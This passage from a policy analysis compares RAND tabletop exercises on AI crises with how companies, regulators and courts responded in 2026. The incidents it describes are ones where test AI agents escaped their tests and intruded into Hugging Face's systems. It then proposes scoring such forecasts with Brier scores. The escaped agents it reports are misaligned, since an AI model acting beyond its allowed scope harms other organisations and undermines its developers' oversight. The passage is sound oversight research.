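*Reporting laws.* A lawyer's correct answer that SB 53 required no report would still have been a poor guide to what California would do, because the suit rests on law that applies to any business. The Federal Trade Commission also relied on general powers. This supports the Trento editors' demand that reporters include rules from outside the field.

As expected, lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One reason, according to The Next Web, is that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale.

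The published frameworks did not require any company to call a victim, and OpenAI had no written duty to notify outside authorities. OpenAI still told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, and it also informed the Commission. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement. OpenAI also locked away the model's weights and delayed training runs of its most advanced models. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it began its search.

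These companies did more than they had promised in writing, whereas employers in Milwaukee did less than they had told interviewers. This may be because a written safety promise, unlike a telephone answer, can expose a company to lawsuits. But the pattern holds only for incidents that became public. If OpenAI did keep more than 50 others to itself, a forecast that it would not disclose an incident would have been right most of the time.

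RAND published findings from the Robot Insurgency exercise in October 2025 and from the European FlowGPT exercise on 1 July 2026, ten days before agents first entered Hugging Face's systems. The findings list problems that governments would face, and can be read as rough predictions.

| Expected behaviour | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments depend on the developer's account | Occurred | The Commission found the companies' documents insufficient and had to ask for more. Anthropic's first explanation did not last |
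| Officials argue about thresholds | Partly occurred | The argument was about legal duties to report, while FlowGPT's players had debated when an attack becomes a national crisis |
| Cooperation between governments is slow | Cannot be judged | The attack on Hugging Face was by one American company's agents on another, and most official contacts are private |
| Nobody knows at first who is responsible | Occurred, for a few days | Hugging Face did not know whose model it was facing |
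| Uncertainty about the attacker leads to aggressive responses | Did not occur | Hugging Face closed the gaps and called the police, and no government is known to have retaliated |

The strongest result is that institutions depend on the developer, although there are exceptions. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and outside researchers found the wiki. Even in these cases, the victims and researchers could describe only what happened on their side. Hugging Face suggested in its published account that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, but the intrusion came from a leading laboratory's own test.

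Slow cooperation is hard to assess. The German wiki incident crossed a border, but published accounts don't show how quickly the American and European authorities spoke to each other. Players in the Robot Insurgency wanted a channel to Beijing before any crisis. A channel now exists on paper, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether either has used it. The two companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face, were investigating together within about a day.

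### Responses that the exercises did not raise

Several important responses do not appear among the issues listed in RAND's published findings from these two exercises:

- A state sued the developer for unfair business practices.
- A rival company responded to the news by searching its own records and found similar incidents.
- The developer brought in outside investigators on terms that let it limit what they could study and publish.
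- The victim's investigators ran into other companies' safeguards. Hugging Face first tried commercial models to analyse the attack, and the providers' filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. It turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

In the FlowGPT scenario, open-weight models were the threat, so a government using a list of issues drawn from it would plan for restricting them. Hugging Face's experience is a reason to keep some of these models available to defenders.

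RAND's format may explain part of the omission, because every player was a member of the same cabinet and nobody played the victim's engineers, a rival's lawyers or a state attorney general. Assigning those roles would probably have produced some of these responses.

### Why the comparison is weak

The scenarios differed greatly from the incidents of 2026, in which no deaths were reported and no person had ordered the attacks. The Robot Insurgency scenario began with deadly attacks, and the attackers in the FlowGPT scenario were criminals. Recommendations for a cabinet facing mass casualties are weak evidence of how a regulator will respond when a test agent copies files, so the absence of aggressive responses does not refute the exercise.

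Nobody recorded probabilities in advance either. A forecaster deserves little credit for predicting that "officials will argue about thresholds", because that is likely after almost any new kind of accident. The exercises also gave no times, so "slow" could mean a delay of three days or three years. Anyone judging the predictions afterwards already knows what happened and can choose a reading that fits. The verdicts in the table above have this weakness too.

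Statements made after July can't count as predictions. Anthropic's new tests of its models and the American proposals for a kill switch, described by Tech Policy Press, both came after the events. The proposals seem to bear out the Robot Insurgency, whose players wanted a way to shut down particular systems, but lawmakers could easily have thought of the idea after reading about Hugging Face.

The incidents aren't independent tests. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the EU handled the two companies together. Six reactions to one wave of publicity provide much less evidence than six reactions to unrelated accidents in different years.

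### Scoring forecasts made in advance

A better test would start before the next incident. The organiser would run the standard case as a simulated interaction with several groups and turn their decisions into forecast probabilities. The questions would need three things that were missing in 2026:

- *An observable response and a deadline.* "A public authority sues or fines the company within 180 days" can be checked. California's suit would count under that wording but not under a 90-day deadline.
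- *A rule for matching.* The forecast should apply to the next publicly known incident in which an agent leaves a test and enters another firm's systems. Separate forecasts would cover the hospital and open-weights variants.
- *A dated record.* An outside body would hold the forecasts, and someone who hadn't seen them would decide which responses had occurred.

The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far such probabilities were from the truth. For N questions,

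> Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better.

Officials also get the best expected score by recording the probability they actually believe. Suppose an official believes that a report is 70% likely to be true. Recording 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Recording 100% to sound decisive gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

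The result means little without a comparison. The natural one is the *base rate*, which is how often each response followed similar past incidents. In this example, ten groups have played the standard case, and a comparable incident happens a year later. The probabilities, base rates and outcomes are invented.

| Response | Exercise | Base rate | Happened? | Exercise's squared error | Base rate's squared error |
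|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tells the victim before the news is public | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Company tells an authority within 15 days of discovery | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Outside investigators publish a report within 60 days | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Company or government withdraws the model from a market within 30 days | 40% | 30% | No | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Authority sues or fines the company within 180 days | 20% | 10% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.81 |
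| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.218** | **0.304** |

The exercise scored better. Dividing the two scores gives the *skill*, the share of the base rate's error that the exercise removed:

> skill = 1 − 0.218 ÷ 0.304 = 0.28

Most of the exercise's remaining error comes from the lawsuit, to which it gave a low probability. One incident is weak evidence of the exercise's accuracy. If the company had not told the victim first, the exercise would have scored 0.338 and done worse than the base rate. Even if its probabilities were exactly right, its expected advantage over the base rate would be only 0.038 per incident, and it would take about 16 incidents for that advantage to exceed the margin of error. That estimate assumes that the incidents and the five responses are independent, and in 2026 they were not.

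The other difficulty is finding a fair base rate. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies told an authority, one of the two victims heard from the company before the news was public, and one company has faced a state lawsuit. These cases would give a base rate of 100% for telling an authority and 50% for each of the other two outcomes, but two cases are too few to treat a report to the authorities as certain. Both also come from the minority of incidents that became public, so they probably overstate how often companies report.

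The same scoring would allow comparisons between institutions. The AI Office and California's Attorney General could each give a probability that they would request documents within 30 days, or open formal proceedings within six months, and outsiders could forecast the same steps. An agency might be reluctant to publish the probability that it will sue a company, so the outside body could keep the figures sealed until the deadline passed. After enough incidents, the scores would show which agencies predict their own actions accurately, and whether they do so better than outsiders.
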